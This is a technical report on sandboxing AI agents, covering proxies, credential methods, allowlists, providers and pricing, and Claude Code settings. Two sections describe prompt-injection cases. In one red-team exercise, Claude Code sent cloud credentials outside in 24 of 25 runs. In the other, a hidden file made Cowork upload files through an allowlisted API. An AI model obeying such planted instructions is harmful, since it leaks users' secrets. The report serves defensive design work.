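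A hostname is enough to tell `pypi.org` from an unknown server, but not a download from an upload, one customer's account from another's, or a harmless file from a private one. Because many sites share the same servers, a connection made under an approved hostname can also sometimes reach a different site. Anthropic and Vercel both acknowledge this limit. Vercel notes that many hosting providers reject such mismatched requests, and it recommends allowing narrow hostnames whose servers don't host anything else.

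### Opening encrypted traffic

To apply finer rules, the proxy has to decrypt the request. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, which runs a large internet delivery network, does this. A certificate authority issues the certificates that programs use to check a website's identity. Cloudflare creates a separate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. When the script connects to a site, the proxy presents a certificate for that site from the sandbox's authority. The script accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy, which decrypts the request, applies the rules and makes a new encrypted connection to the real site.

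The proxy can now read which page or function the script requests, the method (whether it is fetching or sending) and any attached credentials. One of Cloudflare's examples allows only GET requests, which fetch data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar option for the cloud version of Codex. This restriction prevents ordinary uploads, but a web address can contain data, so a fetch from a hostile site can still leak data.

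Finer rules are also easier to get wrong. In Vercel's firewall, a condition such as "paths that start with `/v1/`" selects requests for special treatment but doesn't block the others. A customer who wants to allow only those paths has to add a final rule that rejects everything else.

The main practical problem is that some software breaks. E2B warns that Python's Requests library and the JavaScript runtime Node.js can reject the proxy's certificate because they may use their own lists of trusted authorities. In E2B, the authority can also change when a paused sandbox resumes, which breaks programs that loaded the old one at startup. Daytona, another sandbox provider, sets six variables that direct common tools to the right certificates, according to its *Network Limits (Firewall)*. Programs that accept only one particular certificate still need manual changes.

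A proxy that decrypts traffic handles every password and file that passes through it, so a flaw in it could expose far more than a flaw in one that reads only hostnames. Vercel limits this risk by decrypting traffic only for domains with special rules, whereas Daytona decrypts it for every allowed host in a sandbox created with a domain allowlist. Cloudflare says its proxy adds extremely little delay because it runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but gives no measurements.

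### Three ways to handle a key

An agent often has to prove its identity to another service, for example to push code to GitHub or call a paid API (an interface that lets programs use a service). The simplest method is to put the key in a file or an environment variable in the sandbox, but every program there can then read it. Tuttle points out that malicious code can copy the key elsewhere, and that someone can use it long after the sandbox has stopped.

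OpenAI reduces this risk in the cloud version of Codex by providing stored secrets during setup and removing them before the agent starts, according to its *Agent approvals & security*. That works for downloading a private package, but not for a service the agent has to call during its task. A malicious package installed during setup would still run with both the secrets and an internet connection.

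Another method keeps the main key outside the sandbox and gives the sandbox a short-lived token with limited permissions. In the version Cloudflare describes, the sandbox holds a token that proves its identity and exchanges it for an access token that soon expires. A thief who copies a token that expires after an hour can use it for at most an hour, compared with up to 90 days for a key that is valid that long. But many services don't support the exchange, so the platform has to build its own.

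Anthropic handles GitHub this way when Claude Code runs in its cloud. The sandbox holds a limited credential, and a proxy verifies it and swaps it for the user's real GitHub token. The proxy can also restrict what the agent does. At launch, Anthropic said it could, for example, let the agent push changes only to the configured branch (a separate line of work in a repository). Anthropic's documentation now says that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and refers users to GitHub's own branch protection.

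With the last method, the sandbox holds only a placeholder, a meaningless string that the proxy replaces with the real key as the request leaves. microsandbox, an open-source microVM product, works this way. In some products, the program sends its request without a credential and the proxy adds one. Docker does this for its agent sandboxes, which are microVMs, not ordinary containers.

A compromised agent can't copy a key that never enters the sandbox, but it can still use the key through the proxy. If the key permits deleting a database, the agent can delete it. microsandbox warns that an approved destination receives the real key and could misuse it or send it back. The list of approved destinations therefore has to be narrow. E2B accepts a rule as broad as `*.com`, which would send the key to every .com site the sandbox contacts.

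| Method | What a compromised agent can copy | What it can do during the session | What a thief can do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the sandbox | The key | Anything the key permits | The same, until someone cancels the key |
| Short-lived token in the sandbox, main key outside | The token | Anything the token permits | Nothing after the token expires |
| Placeholder in the sandbox, key added by the proxy | The placeholder | Anything the key permits at approved destinations, within the proxy's rules | Nothing, unless an approved destination has revealed the key |

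The placeholder is the best of the three for most web services, particularly when the key has few permissions. It works only where the proxy can understand and rewrite the request. Vercel, for example, can't add credentials to connections with Postgres databases.

Storing a key this way can also widen network access. In Anthropic's cloud, adding a secret for a host generally lets sessions reach that host even if the network setting would block it. In E2B, a rule that adds a key to requests doesn't open the connection, so the customer has to allow the host separately.

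### An employee with a harmful prompt

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request. Along with ordinary steps, the prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

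That 96% rate is much higher than the success rates on the prompt injection benchmark mentioned earlier, but the two measure different things. The 25 runs repeated a single prompt, so 96% isn't a general failure rate. The instruction also came from the user, and Anthropic's model-level defences rely on the user's intentions to recognise an attack. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them.

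The three methods for handling keys would not have helped much, because the credentials had nothing to do with the agent's task and were in a file on the employee's computer. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have prevented the loss, with a network rule that blocks the outside address and a file rule that stops the agent from reading the credentials.

Claude Code's default sandbox settings restrict network access but let commands read most of the computer's files. When a command tries to reach an unlisted domain, Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it, and someone who has just pasted in a stranger's prompt may well approve the stranger's website. Administrators can prevent this with a setting that blocks unlisted domains without asking.

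After the exercise, employees shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the conversation so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Files that left through an approved address

The other case involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. The security company Prompt Armor found that Cowork could send a user's files to an outsider. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported the finding on 14 January 2026. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the outsider's key for Anthropic's API. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the outsider's Anthropic account.

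The virtual machine held, and the proxy applied its rule correctly. Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API, so the API's address was on the allowlist. The rule was:

pass the request if *host* is in *A*

Here *host* is the destination and *A* is the allowlist. Claude's normal calls and the upload to the outsider's account had the same destination, so both passed. Anthropic replaced this with a rule that also checks the credential:

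pass the request if *host* is in *A* and *token* = *T*

*T* is the token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for the session. An outsider's key is a valid credential for Anthropic's API, but it isn't *T*.

| Request | Destination rule | Destination and token rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal call to Anthropic's API with the session's token | Passes | Passes |
| Upload to Anthropic's API with an outsider's key | Passes | Refused |
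| Upload to a server that isn't on the allowlist | Refused | Refused |

The new rule needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, since the token is inside the encrypted request. Anthropic put this proxy in the virtual machine because, on its own servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program. But code that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Vercel and Cloudflare run their proxies on the host, where they can still identify which sandbox a request came from but the sandboxed code can't alter them.

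### Every function behind the name

Anthropic now recommends treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", not just a filter on destinations as it did before this case, because allowing a domain allows every function that a program can reach there. Allowing programs to call Anthropic's API for model responses also allowed them to upload files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing `github.com` gives access to all of its content, including anything its users have posted.

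Some ready-made allowlists therefore look very broad. The default list for Claude Code in the cloud includes every subdomain of `amazonaws.com` and `googleapis.com`, which cover many services, including storage that any customer can rent. A rule that checks only the destination can't distinguish the user's storage from a stranger's. Docker acknowledges that its default list has similarly broad entries and advises users to remove the ones they don't need.

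Daytona's broader list of "essential services" includes package collections and code hosts, but also Telegram, WhatsApp, the file-sharing service Box and several platforms where anyone can publish a web application. With all of these allowed, the firewall can't reliably prevent untrusted code from sending data out, although Daytona presents it as a way to do so. Customers on the two lowest billing tiers can't replace the list with a narrower one.

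The token check in Cowork fixes the problem for only one domain. To fix it for the others in the same way, a proxy would need a rule for which account, repository or storage area is legitimate on each service. Anthropic's cloud proxy does this for GitHub, serving API requests only for repositories that belong to the session. For most services, someone would have to write the rule by hand, so a shorter allowlist is usually more realistic.

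### What strict rules break

Anthropic tells its cloud customers that package installation fails without network access, and that some package managers don't work properly even through its proxy. The proxy also rejects one of GitHub's two main interfaces, so the standard commands for managing pull requests and issues fail, although Claude has built-in tools for much of the same work. In the strictest setting that Docker's *Local policy* describes, the sandbox blocks even AI model providers, so an agent can't reach its own model until the user adds the address.

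Sandboxes can avoid part of this problem by allowing network access early and restricting it later. Codex in the cloud installs packages while online and then, by default, runs the agent offline. Cloudflare and Vercel let developers tighten the rules while the sandbox is running, as Sandlock does. This works well when developers know in advance what the agent will need. If the agent discovers halfway through its task that a package is missing, it has to stop unless someone opens the network again.

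Web research is harder to schedule because the agent doesn't know in advance which pages it will need. By default, OpenAI gives Codex search results from its own index, so the agent can look things up without fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to hostile pages, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. An index can also lag behind the live web, so an agent may miss a bug fix published the day before.

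Outside tools sometimes bypass the sandbox's network rules. When a user connects Claude Code in the cloud to another service through MCP, the traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and isn't restricted by the session's allowlist. The connection therefore works even when the session's network access is off, which is convenient but also lets the session send data to the service. Anthropic recommends turning off any connection that the task doesn't need.

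### Default settings

Many users never change a default, so the default matters more than the range of options. Defaults differ widely between products. A new Codex session on a laptop has no network access, while Modal's *Networking and security* states that the company's sandboxes can connect to any public address. GitHub's *Network Permissions* states that Agentic Workflows, the company's system for running agents on repositories, starts with access to basic infrastructure only. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes a switch that lets developers block the public internet.

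| Product | Network access at the start |
|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop | Off; the user can approve exceptions |
| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off once the agent starts |
| Claude Code's local sandbox | No domains until the user or an administrator allows them |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | A long allowlist of package collections, code hosts and cloud services |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | An allowlist of basic infrastructure |
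| Docker's agent sandboxes | The user chooses between open, an allowlist ("Balanced") and fully blocked |
| Daytona | "Essential services" only on the two lower tiers, full access on the two higher ones |
| Vercel, E2B and Modal | Open |
| Cloudflare | Open unless the developer switches it off |
| microsandbox | Open to the public internet, closed to private addresses |

Companies that supply a finished agent mostly block or restrict network access by default, while those that rent out sandboxes as a building block mostly leave it open. There is a reasonable case for both. The maker of a coding agent knows roughly what its users need, whereas Modal or E2B can't know whether a customer will run a web scraper or analyse medical records. But an open default leaves customers to set all the network limits themselves, including customers who assume that a product called a sandbox already has them.

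The University of Cambridge advises its developers to start with Docker's Balanced setting and widen access for individual projects. That is sensible for ordinary programming if the developer also trims the broad entries in the setting's list of allowed sites. An agent with access to confidential data needs a much shorter list, or no network access.

Providers are stricter about network access that could endanger their own systems. In microsandbox's cloud, customers can allow or block access to the public internet, but they can't lift the block on private addresses, where a provider's internal services would normally be.

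## What do hosted sandbox services sell, and how do they price it?

A hosted sandbox service rents out computers that exist only while an agent needs them. The customer's program requests a computer over the internet, sends it commands, collects the results and then destroys or pauses it. The provider owns and maintains the physical machines.

*Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion* (Kahn, 2026) gives two reasons to rent a hosted sandbox instead of using a laptop. The agent can keep working after its user closes the laptop, and the rented machine can have only the software and network access that the task requires. The second benefit depends on the customer's settings, because many of these services leave network access open by default.

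### From a call to a computer

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing test. Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* describes the calls the agent's harness could make. `Sandbox.create()` starts a Firecracker microVM from a standard Linux image, an image the customer has prepared, or a snapshot (a saved copy of an earlier sandbox). The harness then uses `runCommand` to copy the code repository into the sandbox, install packages and run the tests. It can wait for each command to finish or run it in the background, as it might for a web server. The agent's code has administrator rights inside the microVM, so it can install any software it needs.

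The sandbox stops when the harness calls `stop()` or when its timeout expires, which is after five minutes by default. Vercel then saves the files and settings, unless the customer has switched this off. If the harness later sends another command, Vercel starts a new microVM from the saved files.

Vercel uses the term "session" for each period when a sandbox is running. A workspace that an agent resumes once a day for a week is one sandbox with seven sessions. The 24-hour limit on Vercel's paid plans applies to each session, so the workspace can last indefinitely.

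Stopping a sandbox this way still interrupts the work, because Vercel saves the files but not the memory. A running database, for example, has to start again. Some competitors also save the memory, so programs continue from where they were; Vercel names Freestyle as one. The difference matters for an agent that has spent ten minutes loading data into memory, but hardly for a script that analyses a table and exits.

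### What the products offer

Most of these services provide a Linux machine with its own kernel. Northflank, a competitor, reports that E2B, Vercel and Fly.io's Sprites all use Firecracker. According to Vercel, Modal offers both gVisor and virtual machines. Docker, whose agent sandboxes run on users' own computers, now also sells a hosted version. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) describes the hosted version as running in microVMs on machines that Docker manages. Developers use the same commands in both places, so they can start work on a laptop and move it to the cloud.

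The products differ more clearly in whether they offer GPUs. Northflank points out that services built on Firecracker can't offer them. E2B confirms that its sandboxes have none, even when they run in a customer's own cloud. An agent in an E2B sandbox can still call an AI model over the internet, but it can't train one at a useful speed. Modal offers GPUs. Daytona has added a GPU sandbox for 3D rendering and design work, according to *‘There will be a CPU crunch’* (Dina, 2026), an interview with Daytona's chief executive, Ivan Burazin. Daytona also sells a Windows sandbox for business software that doesn't run on Linux, and Burazin says no other provider has one.

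The large cloud companies sell two kinds of product. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched Lambda MicroVMs, a direct rival to the smaller services, in June 2026. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) reports that it gives each user session or agent a Firecracker microVM with up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk.

The other kind adds a sandbox to servers that the customer already rents. It usually works through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines and starts them in small groups called pods. AWS Nitro Sandboxes, Google's GKE Sandbox and Microsoft's Pod Sandboxing all put a stronger boundary around each pod. GKE Sandbox lets customers choose gVisor or a microVM, and Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* rates the microVM as stronger. Pod Sandboxing uses Kata Containers, and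 Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* warns that they may read and write files more slowly than ordinary containers.

In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Product | Isolation | Session limit and saved state | GPU | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 1 hour on the free plan, 24 hours on Pro; keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely | None | E2B's cloud, or the customer's own on the Enterprise plan |
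| Daytona | Virtual machine, according to Kahn | Snapshots; can copy a running machine | For rendering and design | Daytona's cloud |
| Modal | gVisor or virtual machine | – | Yes | Modal's cloud |
| Vercel Sandbox | Firecracker microVM | 45 minutes on the free plan, 24 hours on paid plans; saves files | None | Vercel's cloud |
| Cloudflare | Cloudflare's Containers platform | Follows the rules of that platform | – | Cloudflare's network |
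| Fly.io Sprites | Firecracker microVM | Pauses when idle and wakes when a web request arrives | None | Fly.io's cloud |
| Docker Cloud Sandboxes | MicroVM | – | – | Docker's machines, with a matching local version |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | Keeps state for up to 8 hours | None | AWS |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | Virtual machine beside the customer's server | Lasts as long as the pod or task | None | The customer's AWS servers |
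| GKE Sandbox | gVisor or nested microVM | Lasts as long as the pod | – | The customer's Google Cloud servers |
| Azure Pod Sandboxing (preview) | Kata Containers | Lasts as long as the pod | – | The customer's Azure servers |

Few of these products let customers keep the code on machines they control. E2B offers this on its Enterprise plan, which it says has a minimum of $3,000 a month. Beam, a competitor, adds in *E2B Pricing Explained* that the plan requires a one-year commitment. A company with confidential data may find the Kubernetes products easier to justify, since the data can stay in a cloud account the company already uses.

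### How a sandbox starts in milliseconds

To create a machine from nothing, a provider has to copy a disk image to a server, boot a kernel, start the basic programs and often install packages. These steps all take time, so providers make starts look fast by doing most of the work before the customer asks for a machine.

The oldest method is the warm pool, the stock of already booted machines described earlier. If customers request 50 sandboxes a second and each takes 2 seconds to boot, Little's law gives the number that the provider must have in preparation:

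50 per second × 2 seconds = 100 machines

If a sandbox takes 2 seconds to boot, the provider can hand it over immediately only by predicting demand and starting it 2 seconds before the request arrives. At 50 requests per second, 100 machines are booting at any time, and if each reserves 4 GB of memory, together they hold 400 GB that no customer is using yet. With a start time of 60 milliseconds (ms), the same demand needs only 3 machines in preparation.

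A warm pool can run out quickly when demand jumps. If requests rise from 50 to 200 a second while the provider still produces 50 machines a second, the pool shrinks by 150 machines a second. A reserve of 100 finished machines runs out in two-thirds of a second, and after that customers wait for a full boot. Warm pools therefore suit a chat service with steady traffic better than a training run that requests thousands of sandboxes at once.

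Burazin told Kahn that Daytona copies snapshots of configured machines to its servers' physical drives in advance. When an agent needs a machine, Daytona attaches processors and memory to a copy and resumes it. This avoids sending a large disk image across the network at that point. Stored snapshots also take up disk space, which is much cheaper than memory. But the snapshot has to be on the right server already, so the method works best when many agents use the same few configurations.

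If a snapshot includes the contents of memory as well as the disk, the machine resumes with its kernel and programs already running, so nothing has to boot. The same method lets a provider take idle machines off its servers. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Plans Preview of Isolated Agent Compute Engine* (2026) reports that a new Google service suspends idle microVMs and restores them later. Agents spend much of their time waiting, so a provider that does this can serve more customers with the same memory.

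A provider can also copy a machine while it runs. Burazin describes an agent that duplicates its computer, tries a different approach on each copy, and repeats this until one works. A coding agent could, for instance, test two repairs from the same starting point without reinstalling anything. The number of machines doubles with each round, reaching 1,024 after ten rounds if the agent keeps them all, so the harness needs a rule for discarding failures. Each copy also contains any password or key that the original held in memory.

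### Why advertised start times are not comparable

Burazin says Daytona can configure a new sandbox in 60 ms. Kahn contrasts this with the 30 seconds to many minutes that a virtual machine from AWS, Microsoft or Google takes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Daytona resumes a machine it prepared earlier, while a customer of the large clouds may be setting up a general-purpose server from scratch. Lambda MicroVMs, which also launch from snapshots, would be a fairer comparison.

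Other companies' descriptions of start times are even harder to compare. Vercel promises a start in "milliseconds" without giving a number, and says that resuming from a snapshot is faster than starting a fresh sandbox. AWS's EKS Workshop course *Secure AI Agent Execution* teaches customers to supply microVMs "in seconds from warm pools". In a gVisor design published by AWS Labs, Kubernetes adds servers as demand grows, so a sandbox can start quickly if it fits on an existing server but otherwise has to wait for a new one to start.

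A cold start figure means little unless the reader knows when timing started and stopped, whether the snapshot was already on the server, and whether the figure is typical or the best case. Some providers may stop timing when the machine exists, others when the first command returns a result. Package installation time can matter more than these details. If a sandbox starts in 60 ms but takes 40 seconds to install packages, the agent waits about 40 seconds. Saving a snapshot after installation removes most of that delay from later starts, whichever provider the customer uses.

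Limits on how many sandboxes a customer can create also get less attention than boot times, but for a customer starting 1,000 sandboxes, they make a 100 ms difference in boot time irrelevant. A team on Vercel's Pro plan that has been idle can start machines with a total of 150 virtual processors in the first minute, and the allowance then rises by 500 a minute until it reaches 5,000. The team would need roughly three minutes to start 1,000 sandboxes with two processors each. According to Beam, E2B's Pro plan allows five new sandboxes a second, so starting 1,000 would take 200 seconds. E2B's plan includes only 100 running at once, or up to 1,100 with paid additions.

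For a single user, the difference rarely matters either, because each response from the model usually takes much longer. Model training is the main exception. Daytona says Snorkel, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, has created more than one million sandboxes on its platform. If each took 2 seconds to start instead of 60 ms, the extra waiting would add up to about 22 days, spread over many machines. Expensive GPUs might sit idle during some of that time.

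### The bill for a 20-minute session

Providers charge for processor time in two ways. E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* charges for elapsed time, based on the processors and memory the customer has reserved:

cost = (processors × processor rate + memory × memory rate) × running time

The customer pays this whether the code is working or waiting. Vercel charges for the processor only while code uses it, although it still charges for memory the whole time the sandbox runs:

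cost = processor time used × processor rate + memory × memory rate × running time

An example session runs for 20 minutes on a machine with two virtual processors and 4 GB of memory. The agent's code keeps both processors busy for 4 minutes and spends the rest of the time waiting for the model. E2B lists $0.000014 per second for each processor ($0.0504 an hour) and $0.0000045 per second for each gigabyte of memory ($0.0162 an hour). Its price estimator gives a sample usage cost of $166, which matches 1,000 hours on a machine of this size at these rates. Vercel charges $0.128 per hour of processor use and $0.0212 an hour for each gigabyte of memory in its default region.

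| | E2B, elapsed time | Vercel, active processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 × 20 minutes = $0.0336 | 2 × 4 minutes = $0.0171 |
| Memory | 4 GB × 20 minutes = $0.0216 | 4 GB × 20 minutes = $0.0283 |
| Total | $0.0552 | $0.0453 |

Vercel's bill is only 18% lower than E2B's, even though the processors are idle for 80% of the session. Vercel's processor rate is about two and a half times E2B's, and Vercel charges for memory even while the processors are idle. If it also charged for idle processor time at the same rate, the session would cost about 11.4 cents.

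Which service is cheaper depends on how busy the processors are. An hour on this machine costs 16.6 cents at E2B. At Vercel it costs 8.5 cents for memory plus up to 25.6 cents for the processors, depending on how much they are used. The two bills are equal when the processors are busy about 32% of the time, or a little over 6 minutes in a 20-minute session. Vercel is cheaper for an agent that mostly waits for a model, but costs about twice as much as E2B for one that compiles software without a break.

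Vercel's own examples assume the processors are busy 10% of the time, and memory makes up about 77% of the estimated cost in each. A customer who chooses Vercel because it charges for active processor time is therefore paying mostly for memory, and could probably save more by choosing a smaller machine.

E2B doesn't charge for paused sandboxes, so the session would cost about 1.1 cents if the harness paused the machine for all 16 idle minutes. That is unrealistic when the idle time is made up of hundreds of short waits for the model to respond. Pausing makes more sense when an agent waits an hour for a person to approve its plan.

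Other charges can exceed the cost of these sessions. E2B's Pro plan costs $150 a month before any usage, the same as 2,700 of these sessions. Customers without it can run only 20 sandboxes at once, for up to an hour each. Vercel charges $0.08 per gigabyte per month for saved snapshots, so keeping a 10 GB workspace for a month costs 80 cents, more than 17 of these sessions. By default, Vercel deletes snapshots 30 days after their last use. It doesn't charge for downloads such as packages, but Enterprise customers pay $0.15 per gigabyte for data the sandbox sends out.

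Daytona and Modal appear to charge similar amounts. In April 2026, *Sandbox Pricing Calculator*, a comparison site, listed Daytona at the same rates as E2B, also charged by elapsed time. It listed Modal at $0.071 per hour of active processor time and $0.024 an hour per gigabyte of memory, which would make the example session cost about 4 cents. According to Cloudflare's *Pricing*, the company charges the rates of its general container service, including charges for disk space and outgoing traffic. By default, Cloudflare also counts each command or file operation towards a limit, which is 50 per user request on its free plan. An agent that reads 30 files and runs 20 commands in one request would reach it.

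### Daytona and the demand from model training

Burazin, Goran Draganić and Vedran Jukić founded Daytona in 2023 to automate the setup of programming environments for large companies. When they saw that agents would need computers too, they gave up their existing customers and rebuilt the product. Burazin says they had about three months of revenue in the bank at the time.

In October 2026 Daytona announced that it had raised $60 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Kahn. The investment firm FirstMark led the round, but about $50 million came from existing investors. Daytona has now raised about $91 million in total and has around 30 employees.

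Burazin says Daytona's annualised revenue grew 25-fold between January and September 2026, an average of 50.9% a month. The two figures are consistent, since eight months at that rate gives about 27-fold growth. Dina reports almost the same monthly rate over 18 months, which compounds to more than 1,600-fold. Only a company that started with very little revenue could grow that much, and the percentages aren't enough to work out its current revenue.

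Daytona's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, as well as Cursor and Cognition, which make coding agents. Many leading AI companies use its sandboxes to let models practise tasks repeatedly during training and testing. Burazin told Dina that agents use Daytona to "go to school and go to work". School is post-training, when developers further train a model that has already learned from large amounts of data, for example on tasks it has to complete, and work is everything agents do for users afterwards.

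About 70% of Daytona's revenue comes from post-training, according to Burazin, which helps explain why the company advertises quick starts and copies of identical machines. Both are especially useful in a training run, which may start thousands of sandboxes together, use each one briefly and then discard it. Burazin says Daytona is at least 36% faster for these jobs than Kubernetes, which most teams use first, and that the time saved keeps scarce GPUs busy. These are a seller's figures, but the claim about GPUs is plausible, because a GPU sits idle while it waits for a sandbox to return a result.

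The same 70% is also a risk, because AI labs have skilled engineers and large computing budgets. If a few of them moved this work to their own systems, Daytona could lose much of its income. Burazin also expects growth from agents at work. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and Burazin says it has a computer behind every chat. He estimates that Muse would need $2.8 billion worth of sandboxes to serve 100 million users, or $28 per user. At the Daytona rates listed in April, $28 buys about 170 hours on the two-processor machine from the example above. Meta would surely negotiate a lower price, so the estimate reflects Daytona's hopes more than Meta's likely spending.

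### Do agents need a separate cloud?

Burazin says many investors asked why Daytona should exist when AWS could do the same thing. Burazin replies that the large clouds built nearly everything on a few core services, designed to keep their machines as fully used as possible, while agents need thousands of machines at once, each with different software, ready immediately and easy to copy. Burazin thinks a large cloud could match Daytona only by creating a whole new company inside its existing services, which would be possible but not easy.

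Google engineers Venkatapathy and Jnagal (2026) agree with part of this. They write in *Agent Compute Engine deep dive* that traditional cloud services can't run hundreds of millions of agents well because they weren't designed for that. Google built Agent Compute Engine, the service that suspends idle microVMs, in response. EconoTimes reports that Google's Gemini work agent already runs on it, although customers had no firm preview date or price as of October. The large clouds can evidently do the rebuilding Burazin considers difficult, at least for their own agents.

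Google also argues the opposite, that existing systems are a good starting point. Google Cloud calls Kubernetes the most suitable foundation for running agents because it is mature, secure and able to grow, though it accepts that Kubernetes still has to evolve. In November 2026 Google made Agent Substrate 1.0, its open infrastructure for agents, generally available on its Kubernetes service (Bradstock, 2026, *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*). Google is backing both a new service and an old one, so it probably doesn't consider the question settled.

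Another advantage of AWS is that many companies already keep their data there. AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic runs the model and the agent loop, while the commands run in a microVM that the customer controls. The customer decides what software, network access and files the agent gets. A company that already trusts AWS with those files doesn't need to send them to a start-up.

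#### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Nitro Sandboxes is the strongest support for the large clouds' argument about isolation. AWS launched it on 9 November 2026, according to *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026). Customers can give a pod its own virtual machine and kernel by adding one line to the pod's configuration, without changing the existing application or its container image. AWS says each pod gets the isolation of a dedicated server.

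According to Vaughan-Nichols' *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security Boundary* (2026), the customer's rented server launches the sandboxes and supplies their processors and memory. AWS's Nitro hypervisor runs each sandbox beside that server instead of inside it, which avoids the slowdown of nested virtual machines. AWS claims processor and memory performance close to that of the bare hardware. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls the sandboxes Firecracker microVMs, a detail missing from Vaughan-Nichols' account of the hypervisor.

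The standard mode protects the server and neighbouring pods from code inside a sandbox. A "confidential" mode also protects the sandbox from the server's administrators. In that mode, AWS can withhold decryption keys until the hypervisor supplies cryptographic proof of which code is running. An agent could then read medical records without exposing them to the customer's own administrators.

Vaughan-Nichols argues that customers can trust the product because Nitro dates from 2017. Nitro's age is good evidence that they can trust the hypervisor, which has separated AWS customers from one another for years, but weaker evidence that they can trust the new software that creates many sandboxes from one server. Cross notes that customers still have to write their own network rules.

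AWS doesn't charge extra for Nitro Sandboxes, but customers pay for the underlying server even when its sandboxes are idle. InfoQ, citing the documentation, reports that a server can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, so one with 16 virtual processors can hold 80. It also reports that customers get only half the compute on servers whose processor cores each run two threads at once, which could double the real price of demanding work. A company with steady demand and spare servers may still find Nitro Sandboxes cheaper than a hosted service, but one that needs 1,000 sandboxes for ten minutes a day probably won't.

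Daytona's growth shows strong demand for fast sandboxes, but we can't tell from it which side is right, because the figures end in September 2026, when the large clouds had only begun to sell such sandboxes. Lambda MicroVMs had been available for only about three months, Nitro Sandboxes didn't exist yet, and customers couldn't yet use Agent Compute Engine.

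## Which sandboxes can people run on their own machines?

Developers who don't want to rent a sandbox can run one on a laptop or their company's servers. Most of the software is free, and some coding agents include a sandbox.

### Sandboxes inside coding agents

Codex and Claude Code both come with a sandbox that restricts ordinary processes without running a second kernel. According to *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock with seccomp on Linux. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and Anthropic has released the sandbox code as an open-source program called sandbox-runtime.

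The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code initially let commands read almost the whole computer, write only in the working folder and use the network only with approval. The main difference is that Codex's sandbox is on by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn theirs on with the command `/sandbox`.

On a Mac, that command is enough. On Linux, users first have to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to a security policy that stops bubblewrap from working. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. On an unattended machine, there may be nobody to see the warning.

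When its sandbox is on, Claude Code can run commands inside it without asking for approval. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. That figure doesn't measure attacks prevented, but fewer prompts can also help prevent attacks, because people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

Some commands, such as Docker, don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic suggests listing Docker as an exception so that it runs outside. When the sandbox causes another command to fail, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, but only with the user's permission. Users can turn off these retries.

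Developers can also use sandbox-runtime without Claude Code, for example to sandbox an MCP server. Claude Code's own sandbox doesn't restrict MCP servers, which run directly on the host.

### A policy for a Python project

The settings below would suit a Python project that needs to install packages and write temporary files. They go in the project's own Claude Code settings file.

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
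    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "allowWrite": ["/tmp/build"],
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["pypi.org", "files.pythonhosted.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `enabled` | Turns the sandbox on |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Makes Claude Code stop with an error if the sandbox can't start |
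| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | When false, stops Claude from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| `allowWrite` | Lets commands write in `/tmp/build` as well as the project folder |
| `denyRead` | Stops commands from reading the user's home folder, where login keys usually are |
| `allowRead` | Makes an exception for the project folder, which is often inside the home folder |
| `allowedDomains` | Lets commands reach the site that lists Python packages and the one that delivers them |

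The dot after `allowRead` means the project folder when it is in the project's settings file, but in the user's personal settings it means the folder where Claude Code keeps its own configuration, so the same lines there would leave the project unreadable. Blocking the home folder can also break tools that store their settings in it, and the user then has to allow those tools' folders one at a time.

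Claude's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox, so a user who wants to protect a key should also deny access to it in those tools' separate permission rules.

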